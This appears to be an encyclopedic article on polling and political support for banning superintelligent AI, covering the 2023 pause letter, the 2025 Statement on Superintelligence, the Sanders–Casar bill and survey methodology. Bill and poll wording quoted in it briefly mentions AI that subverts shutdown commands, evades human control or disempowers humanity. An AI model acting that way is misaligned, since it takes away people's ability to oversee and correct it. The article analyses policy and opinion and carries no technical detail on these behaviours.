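# Public and political support for banning superintelligent AI

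## What a ban would forbid, and how support for it is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies aim to build it. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, public figures and politicians have argued that governments should stop them, or at least make them wait. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an early and widely noticed open letter that asked AI laboratories for a halt of at least six months. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to write a prohibition into US law.

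Pollsters have followed this debate from the start and found majorities for many of the restrictions they described. How much weight such a majority deserves depends on which options the question offered, whom the pollster reached, and whether respondents would keep their opinion under any pressure.

### Where superintelligence begins

Advocates of a ban define superintelligence in different ways. The October 2025 signatories mean systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, sets a lower threshold. It covers systems that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The press release that went with the summary,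 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence" and systems that have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

The gap between matching and surpassing is large. A machine that was as good as a competent professional at most office work, but not better than the best humans at any of it, would be banned under the summary's definition but not the statement's. The bill's text could settle the matter, but the sponsors had not yet released it in full when they made their announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

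Poll questions are even less precise. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US group that polls on AI regulation, asked voters about AI systems "smarter than humans" without defining "smarter".

### Four demands that people confuse

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence. It is permanent if the law provides no way for it to end, and Sanders's office uses the word "permanently". A conditional ban ends once stated conditions are met. The October 2025 statement calls for a conditional ban, which its signatories would lift after a scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Someone who hopes for superintelligence eventually, but thinks nobody yet knows how to control it, can sign the statement while still opposing a permanent ban. One signatory, the blogger thezvi, included the qualification "For Now" in his title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence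 For Now*.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI more powerful than today's, whether or not the result would be superintelligent. The 2023 letter proposed one on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and its signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general. A pause covers far more systems than a ban on superintelligence, but for a much shorter time, so people who support one may not support the other. A biologist whose research depends on next year's models may accept a ban but reject a pause. Someone who wants to give regulators time to catch up may favour a pause and see no need for a ban.

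Mandatory standards are binding safety rules under which development may continue. For example, S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would prohibit companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they comply with a federal evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. A supporter of this approach can accept a company building superintelligence that passes the tests, which a supporter of a permanent ban would oppose whatever the results.

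These combinations are common among real respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the published results of its June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it, while 66% preferred mandatory standards to a policy labelled a "ban". The two shares add up to 148%, so at least 48% of the weighted sample must have given both answers. The answers are consistent because the "ban" was a pause that would have made it illegal, for the time being, to build anything more powerful than existing systems.

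A cap is a ceiling on AI capability that stays in force for years or decades. Capability is hard to measure directly, so designers of caps limit something easier to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper cites an estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ceiling for new models is lower than what companies had already used. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades", which makes the proposal a conditional ban enforced by a cap.

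Politicians also combine these demands. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a permanent ban and a pause that ends when a new federal regulator has its rules in place. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement in support of a different demand, a moratorium on building AI data centres. Headlines reporting that some share of Americans "want to ban AI" can be based on support for any of these.

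### How a poll arrives at its number

Some polls on AI survey all adults, while others survey only registered voters or likely voters, meaning people the pollster expects to vote in the next election. Lawmakers care most about likely voters, but who counts as one depends partly on the pollster's judgment, and likely voters can differ from other adults in age and political interest.

Polls also differ in how they choose respondents. In a random sample, also called a probability sample, everyone on a near-complete list of the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters who run random-sample panels in the United States often draw addresses from the Postal Service's files and mail those households an invitation to answer surveys online. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered, typically through an advertisement or a website that pays for answers. Opt-in panels are cheap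 and fast, and the AI Policy Institute used them in June 2026.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measures how much accuracy is lost by using opt-in samples. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three random-sample panels and three opt-in samples, weighted all six alike, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The random-sample panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Each sample had about 5,000 members, enough to keep chance error below 1.5 points, so most of the opt-in error was bias that a larger sample would not have removed. Pew tested facts about people's lives, such as smoking and employment, and error on opinions may be smaller or larger. Pew also conceded that recent election polls are an exception to the advantage of random samples. On turnout,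 its own comparison favoured the opt-in samples, because the random-sample panels overstated voting in 2020 by 8 or 9 points.

No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one to correct the mix. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Of its 1,007 respondents, 823 (82%) reached a follow-up question reserved for those who had voted in 2024, but voters make up 95% of the weighted results. Each non-voter therefore counted for roughly a quarter as much as each voter.

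Weighting usually makes a survey less precise, which widens its margin of error. Under simple random sampling, the 95% margin for a share p among n respondents is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is one half. For the June survey's 1,007 respondents, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or about 3.1 points either way. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, gives a margin of ±4.2 points. That margin corresponds to n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.042)², or about 545. By this calculation, the 1,007 weighted answers are about as precise as 545 answers from a simple random sample.

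The ratio between the two numbers, here about 1.85, is the design effect. The institute's report does not state a design effect, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that weighting explains the wider margin. The formula can be checked against a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which published every term. The center interviewed 1,330 adults and stated a design effect of 1.68. Dividing the sample by the design effect gives an effective sample of about 792, and the formula then yields the ±3.5 points that the center reported.

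Not every pollster makes this adjustment. A May 2026 poll described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* sampled 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reported a margin of ±3 points. The pollsters weighted their data, but the formula gives ±3 only when weights are ignored. Part of the gap between this margin and the other poll's ±4.2 is probably due to how the two were calculated, so comparing them directly would overstate the difference in precision.

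Margins of error are larger for subgroups. The June survey had about 339 Republicans, and if weighting reduced precision as much for them as for the full sample, their margin was about 7 points. Party differences of two or three points in a poll of that size could easily be sampling error.

A deeper objection to the ±4.2 is that the formula assumes random selection, and an opt-in panel is not randomly selected. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main US body, lets pollsters report precision for opt-in samples only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind the figure and how they checked its assumptions (*Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute published its weighting variables but no such model. In May, the pollster Langer (2026) reminded an AAPOR conference that the association calls a margin of sampling error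 for an opt-in sample "misleading". It seems best to treat ±4.2 as a lower bound on the uncertainty. With a wider margin, a result of 82% would still show a clear majority, but a result of 52% is too close to half to show one.

### Why wording matters

People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, almost regardless of what they say. Opt-in panels add to this problem. In the Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, against 1 to 2% on the random-sample panels. Pew attributed this to people who make little or no effort to answer truthfully. The AI Policy Institute's 82% came from an agree-or-disagree item, and the item before it asked voters to agree that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. Some inflation is likely, though the poll's attention checks will have removed part of it, and nothing in the Pew figures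 suggests an effect large enough to account for the majority.

Another concern is that many respondents have no opinion until someone asks for one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023, warned that AI was so new to most people that questions might elicit "pseudo-opinions". Answers made up on the spot depend heavily on how the question is put. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves. The two polls also offered different answer options, so the gap cannot be attributed to the description alone, but a difference of 39 points suggests that many respondents did not have settled views.

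The format of a question matters as much as its wording. A support-or-oppose question asks about only one policy, so its total includes people who would have been happy with something milder. A forced choice between policies shows which one respondents prefer, but not which others they would accept. The pollster can also greatly influence the result by how they describe the rival policy. In the June survey, the standards option listed the dangers it would prevent, including AI-made bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The "ban" option listed no particular danger and said only that stronger systems would be delayed until there was proof of safety.

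It matters who commissioned a poll, partly because the sponsor chooses which questions are asked. AAPOR's rules require pollsters to name the sponsor and the original funder, and to publish the exact wording along with any preceding context that might sway the answers. The AI Policy Institute sponsored its own survey and wrote the questionnaire, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for the prohibition it has polled on. Sponsorship does not make a result false, and the AI Policy Institute published its questions in full, so anyone can judge them.

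### Four tests of deep support

A large percentage can be shallow. Four tests help to tell whether support for a ban would survive contact with politics.

Majority support for a ban may depend on what alternative the poll offers. The cleanest way to test this is to keep the ban's wording fixed and change only the alternative. The AI Policy Institute did this with a ban on local data centres, and support fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

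Polls can test whether support holds when the question names what people would give up. In a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found respondents receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals it tested. Those proposals were milder than a ban. A long halt would have greater downsides, and Scher and colleagues, who want one, list lost benefits from AI, the end of the US technological lead, losses to industry and financial markets, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. A poll that mentions only "slower innovation" doesn't test whether people would support a halt despite all these downsides.

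Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or rank their concerns. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported a pause, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and a lawmaker can safely ignore a majority like that. Better evidence of salience would come from asking people whether a candidate's position on AI would change their vote, and better still from elections in which it did. In the June sample, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this is weaker evidence because it is a prediction about other people.

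Only asking comparable samples the same question over several years can show whether an opinion lasts. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more concerned than excited. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021, when the wording differed slightly, and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every reading since, through June 2026. Opinion on AI can therefore change sharply within months and then stay stable for years. But lasting concern doesn't establish lasting support for a ban, because people can stay concerned while changing their minds about what the law should forbid.

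## The first polls, from the 2023 pause letter to mid-2025

### The pause letter and the response in Congress

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, arguing that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to society and that nobody was planning for those risks with enough care. It asked for a fairly narrow halt of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, that people could keep using systems already on the market.

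Much of the attention went to the signatories. On 29 March Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 of them in Fortune, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. The total later passed 30,000, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

Congress did not turn the proposal into law. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* (2023), an August report on an early poll, described Congress as still weighing how to regulate the industry. Many AI executives had asked lawmakers for guardrails, and some people doubted that Congress had the expertise to enforce suitable ones.

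### YouGov's pause question

On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether people would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Support was 69%, including 41% who were strongly in favour, while 13% were opposed and 18% took no side.

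YouGov's question gave reasons for a pause but none against it. It was also vague about what would be paused. The letter had specified systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the poll mentioned only "certain large-scale AI systems" and "some kinds of AI development". People worried about faked videos and people worried about human extinction could both say yes with different systems in mind.

YouGov tested the first of these problems a few days later. Between 7 and 11 April it surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel and randomly assigned each of them one of three versions of the question. The shortest version dropped the letter altogether and simply asked about the pause, and 57% supported it while 22% opposed it. The original wording produced 61% and 19%. A third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and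 economic benefits", and there the result was 60% to 20%. (Later write-ups often give the range as 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against, a point away from YouGov's own account.)

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the groups were small. If each version went to about 333 people, chance could produce a gap of roughly 7 points between two groups, before allowing for weighting. The test therefore shows that one-sided wording didn't create the majority, though it could still have added 5 points.

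The difference between the two surveys was larger. Support for the same wording was 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the first sample was huge and the margin of error for the second group was only about 5 points. By the second survey, the letter was older news. That survey also covered only citizens, and its respondents had just considered nine ways humanity might end, which may have made AI seem less urgent. Whatever the cause, an 8-point shift between two AI polls is weak evidence that the public has changed its mind.

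### Rethink Priorities' test

Later in April, Rethink Priorities tested whether YouGov's majority would hold with a more neutral question. Its version mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and it added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders". Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

The organisation recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who answered the questions and passed its attention checks. It then adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. It built a statistical model of how answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and used the model to predict the answer for every combination of those characteristics. It then averaged the predictions, weighting each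 by how common that combination is among US adults. This method can correct for a sample with too many graduates, for instance, but not for ways in which Prolific's users differ from other people of the same age, education and politics.

Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral framing might explain the lower support. That is possible, but YouGov's balanced version had not reduced support compared with the one-sided original. The neutral option does not explain much of the difference either. Among people who took a side, 67% favoured a pause in Rethink Priorities' poll, compared with 75% on YouGov's balanced question.

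The source of the sample may matter more. In late 2024 Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 people on Prolific and 1,099 people from Ipsos and other commercial panels. In the Prolific sample, 57% wanted to ban the development of sentient AI (AI capable of feeling), compared with 66% in the other sample. Prolific users also saw less risk in AI generally, and that difference remained after the researchers controlled for demographics. The 9-point gap on sentient AI happens to match the gap between Rethink Priorities' 51% and YouGov's 60%.

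This doesn't show that the higher figure is right, because the question was different and neither sample was random. Pauketat and her co-authors regard the Ipsos sample as more representative, but commercial panels can also contain people who agree with whatever they read. The polls suggest that in the spring of 2023 between half and three-fifths of Americans would have endorsed a six-month pause if asked, and that supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

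Fear of extinction was only one reason for this. In YouGov's second survey, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in the Rethink Priorities survey, the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. People who expected extinction within 50 years tended to support a pause, but so did people who expected AI to do more harm than good or worried about it in daily life. Support did not visibly differ by party.

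Rethink Priorities concluded that campaigners could expect the public to welcome well-designed regulation, but that more extreme positions might have "little mass appeal", partly because so many people expected AI to do good.

### From pausing AI to preventing superintelligence

In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters. Of these, 82% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*. The poll also found that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats worried that AI threatens humanity's existence.

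In a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for AIPI, conducted from 2 to 6 September 2023, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. The result became known mainly through a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, which PC Gamer then picked up in *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. AIPI's press release on the survey, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, does not mention this result.

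The 63% result is more ambiguous than the headlines suggested. PC Gamer quotes the question as being about "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence", but reports the result as support for preventing it. A policy of delay could still allow superintelligence to be built in ten years' time. The article also equates superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that many people use for AI that only equals humans across most tasks. It seems safest to take the result as evidence that voters wanted the law to delay superintelligence, but not necessarily to prevent it forever.

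Even on that reading, the result is hard to square with Rethink Priorities' expectation and looks odd beside another AIPI finding from 2023. When AIPI asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", only 49% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys. Voters thus seemed keener to prevent a technology altogether than to pause research on it.

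The difference most likely comes from what each question proposed to stop. Nobody uses superintelligence or has a job that depends on it, so respondents see nothing they would lose by preventing it. "Advanced artificial intelligence research" sounds like something that already goes on in hospitals and universities. The September voters made a similar distinction, as they also backed, by 55% to 24%, a proposal in Congress to widen access to AI education, research and training. AI Impacts concluded from the whole year's polling that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

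Legal enforcement may also have put some people off. YouGov did not tell respondents who would impose the pause, and the letter it described was an appeal to researchers, so respondents could have pictured companies stopping voluntarily. The two pollsters' questions differ in too many ways to isolate this effect, but it matters when citing the 2023 pause polls in support of legislation.

In the release, AIPI said it existed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and promised to advocate guardrails on developing superintelligence. YouGov did the fieldwork, which is some protection against a skewed sample.

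### The Sentience Institute's surveys

A second 2023 survey, run by the Sentience Institute, included direct questions about a ban. The institute, which studies attitudes towards animals and AI, has run its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. For a supplement from May to July 2023, it questioned 1,099 US adults from commercial panels and weighted the answers to match the census (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63% supported banning the development of AGI that is smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems.

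Both surveys found a majority, but the match with AIPI's 63% is partly a coincidence. Pauketat and colleagues calculate agreement only among people who had an opinion, whereas AIPI counted everyone. If the AIMS ban question was also scored only among people with an opinion, the comparable AIPI figure is 80% (63 out of the 79 who took a side). Wording such as "ban" and AIPI's restriction to voters may each explain some of the difference.

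The AIMS results also give a rough measure of respondents' tendency to agree with a question however it is worded. When asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% said yes, but when asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. If everyone had answered consistently, no more than 29% would have been opposed, so the wording shifted the result by at least 8 points. An adjustment of the same size would lower support for the ban from 63% to about 55%, a much narrower majority.

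In the same survey, 70% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, 71% a ban on "AI-enhanced humans" and 72% a ban on "robot-human hybrids". The researchers defined sentience for respondents but not the other two terms. The ban on smarter-than-human AI had the least support of the four, at 63%. The policy summary raises the possibility that people support bans on human-AI integration because they see all advanced AI as risky, and the same doubt applies to the 63%. People who would ban anything that sounds like science fiction still matter politically, but they may not have thought about superintelligence in particular.

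Some respondents may have thought that smarter-than-human AI already existed. In three surveys in the AI Impacts review, 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents said AI was already more intelligent than people. To them, a ban on smarter-than-human AI would forbid products already on sale.

### Did support grow?

No US poll series from these years shows whether opinion on superintelligence changed. The Sentience Institute asked about smarter-than-human AGI only once, in a supplement designed as a one-off, and AIPI's September question has only one known result.

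In mid-2023, the Sentience Institute repeated YouGov's question about a pause and found 69% in favour, the same share as in YouGov's first survey. AI Impacts lists another YouGov poll from that year with 56% in support and 20% opposed, close to the 57% and 22% for the short version of the question in April. (Another result on the list shows 80% in support, but its four answers add up to 99%, so it probably left out the undecided.) These figures suggest that support held up for several months after the letter had left the news, but they stop in 2023 and vary more by pollster than by date.

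The longest series of polls is about sentient AI, not superintelligent AI. In the main AIMS survey, support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, with almost the same methods each time. The last wave was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,023 people. If the earlier waves were similarly precise, chance would rarely produce the full 8-point rise, though it could explain either 4-point step. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the trends.

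The surrounding questions may also have affected the answers. In 2023, support for banning sentient AI was about 70% in the supplement, which focused on risk and safety, and 62% in the main survey. That gap is as large as the main survey's rise over three years, a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT. The rise is probably real, because the main survey's surrounding questions stayed the same. But sentience is different from superintelligence, and someone may oppose creating machines that can suffer without objecting to very intelligent ones.

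### What pollsters asked in 2024 and early 2025

After 2023, pollsters mostly asked about regulation. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) lists no US poll between January 2024 and June 2025 about banning smarter-than-human AI. The list isn't exhaustive, but the advocacy group had good reason to include such a poll, which would have supported its argument.

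Two polls from this period found majority support for tighter AI regulation. In September 2024, YouGov found that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a year earlier and a higher share than for any of the other 39 industries it asked about. In a January 2025 AIPI poll, 73% said companies should have to meet safety standards and get a government board's approval before releasing advanced models. Support was identical among Democrats and Republicans, and only 7% of respondents wanted no regulation.

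Few of these polls made people choose between a restriction and a plausible milder policy. In July 2024 AIPI offered a choice only between a "careful, controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, and 75% chose the careful approach. In a 2023 poll by the firm Public First that included a middle option, 39% of Americans said AI development should continue at around its current pace, while 33% wanted to slow it down and 11% wanted to accelerate it. When AIPI offered only slower or faster development that year, 72% chose slower and 12% faster. The questions differed in other respects, but it looks as though many people who pick "slower" would settle for the current pace if that were an option.

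Pollsters also did not establish that many people cared enough to act on their views. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans in 2023 considered AI the most important political issue. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. AIPI conceded in September 2023 that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

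In January 2024, AIPI asked voters about candidates in their own district, and 76% preferred one who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. The result shows which side of the issue voters were on, but not how many would have given up a candidate they preferred on the economy or immigration to elect one who supports regulation.

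## The October 2025 statement and the survey published with it

### One sentence and two conditions

American pollsters had largely stopped asking about a ban by the time the Future of Life Institute took up the question again. On 22 October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence with a short preamble. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

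The statement sets no threshold for either condition. It does not specify which scientists would have to agree, or whether the public would express its buy-in through polls, an election or a legislative vote. Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to end the ban, because the text only rules out lifting it before they are met.

How long one expects such a ban to last depends on whether one thinks superintelligence can be made safe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, described superintelligence as by definition a power "that we could neither understand nor control" in the institute's launch release,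 Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (which the institute's website now dates to March 2026). If Fry is right, nobody could ever meet the safety condition, so the ban would be permanent.

The 2023 pause letter was more concrete, with a named model and a six-month limit, and it would have stopped work that companies were already doing. The 2025 statement has no end date, but it would let companies keep building stronger systems as long as these fell short of superintelligence. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, stressed this point at the launch, arguing in an interview carried by Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial* that people can favour more powerful AI tools, for instance to cure cancer, and still oppose superintelligence. This makes the statement easy to sign. The musician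 will.i.am, who has embraced AI in making music, could sign it without changing how he works.

In the preamble, the Future of Life Institute says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who privately opposes superintelligence may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, but she has less to fear from speaking out once she can point to Nobel laureates who agree with her.

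### How many people signed

More than 700 people had signed when the statement appeared, according to Diario Extra. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatures the same day, and by the evening the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000. The institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from about the end of October, put the total at "almost 65,000". The statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures, so roughly half had arrived in the first ten days, while the story was in the news.

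The signature counts are weak evidence of public opinion. The institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. For signatures it labels "verified", it also contacts the person or finds a public declaration. These checks limit fraud, but they don't make the signatories representative. People who want superintelligence have no matching list to sign, and the total depends heavily on how many people heard about the petition. Signatories also come from many countries, and even if all 134,015 were American, they would make up only about one in 2,000 US adults.

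The signature count is more useful for comparing campaigns. The 2023 letter eventually gathered over 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, and the new statement had almost twice as many within ten days. That suggests a larger or better-organised following, though some of the growth may have come from AI being much better known by then.

### The signatories and their reasons

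The signatories' identities matter more to the statement's purpose than their number. The scientists who signed included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The institute counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories at the launch and eight by the end of the month. Bengio expected AI to surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He wanted scientists to first work out how to build systems that cannot harm people, whether through faulty goals or malicious use, and the public to have a much stronger say. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The institute's newsletter does not list the heads of those companies among the notable signatories.

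Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, both from the populist right, signed the statement. According to Castanet, the organisers were trying to reach Trump's political movement at a time when his White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI. The launch release quotes neither man, so it doesn't include their arguments for signing.

Religious leaders gave moral reasons. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was an early supporter and adviser of Trump, called creating superintelligent machines unnecessary, as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, worried that a race without moral limits would spoil AI's potential to relieve suffering. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed too.

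The former officials included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The release quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, but not Rice or Mullen. Wolfsthal argued that nobody should unleash such a technology until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. His condition seems to apply to releasing superintelligence, whereas the statement would forbid developing it. Seven former members of Congress from both parties signed, but the newsletter mentions no serving members.

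The celebrities who signed the statement attracted the headlines. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertising, and claimed that this is what big companies mean by superintelligence. But the products he objected to are already on the market, and a ban on superintelligence would not remove them.

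The signatories could agree on a prohibition despite having different concerns, partly because the statement was short and did not require them to endorse each other's reasons or choose a method of enforcement.

### Objections and replies

This brevity also drew criticism. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that published its own one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained that the statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. The objection is serious because signatories who agree on the sentence might still disagree on what governments should measure and how they should deal with foreign developers.

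The blogger Scott Alexander replied that public statements of consensus motivate people to develop the details. There is some evidence for this. A draft bill that Sanders released in March 2026 quoted the statement, and six months later he and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, though they might have written it anyway. Still, it would be strange to expect a finished enforcement plan before anyone had shown support for the goal.

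Other critics see warnings about superintelligence as advertising, because such warnings imply that AI companies are about to build something almost all-powerful. In Axios's later summary of this view, society should pay attention to AI's "human-scale impact" instead. Tegmark told Agence France-Presse that building superintelligence would be unacceptable whether it took two years or fifteen. His argument addresses critics who think the technology is too distant to worry about, but not those who think the warnings distract from present harms.

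The White House rejected the statement's premise. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. A week before the launch, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports both remarks. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.

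### What the survey found

The institute released a survey with the statement and used it to argue that superintelligence lacked public support. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and were asked how each should be developed.

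Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes people as "not bought in" if they thought the technology should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. It classes people as "bought in" if they favoured developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and calls another group "ambiguous". The table combines Bryson Gillette's figures with those in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and in Transformer.

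| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once confirmed safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |

The widely quoted 64% combines the 30% who never want superhuman AI with the 34% who chose the position closest to the statement's. Adding them is reasonable, because people who never want it presumably don't want it now. But the institute's launch release described all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, and many of the 30% might object if scientists declared superintelligence safe and governments lifted the ban. The survey options, as Bryson Gillette summarises them, also concern what ought to happen and mention no law, penalty or cost.

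The institute overstated another result even more. The survey found that 5% wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible, which the launch release presents as 5% support for "the current status quo of unregulated development". The release also quotes Tegmark as claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reports that Sanders later cited polling that 95% opposed an uncontrolled race. The remaining 95% includes the ambiguous 16% and about 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. Normal business processes are arguably the status quo, in which case about 16% supported it (the 5% plus the 11%).

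Respondents also rated several approaches to advanced AI separately. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, while 12% opposed strong regulation. An immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64% support, so at least 37% of respondents supported both, even though one lets development continue and the other halts it. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was at least as popular with them. Some respondents evidently agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, and others may have been happy with anything stricter than current rules.

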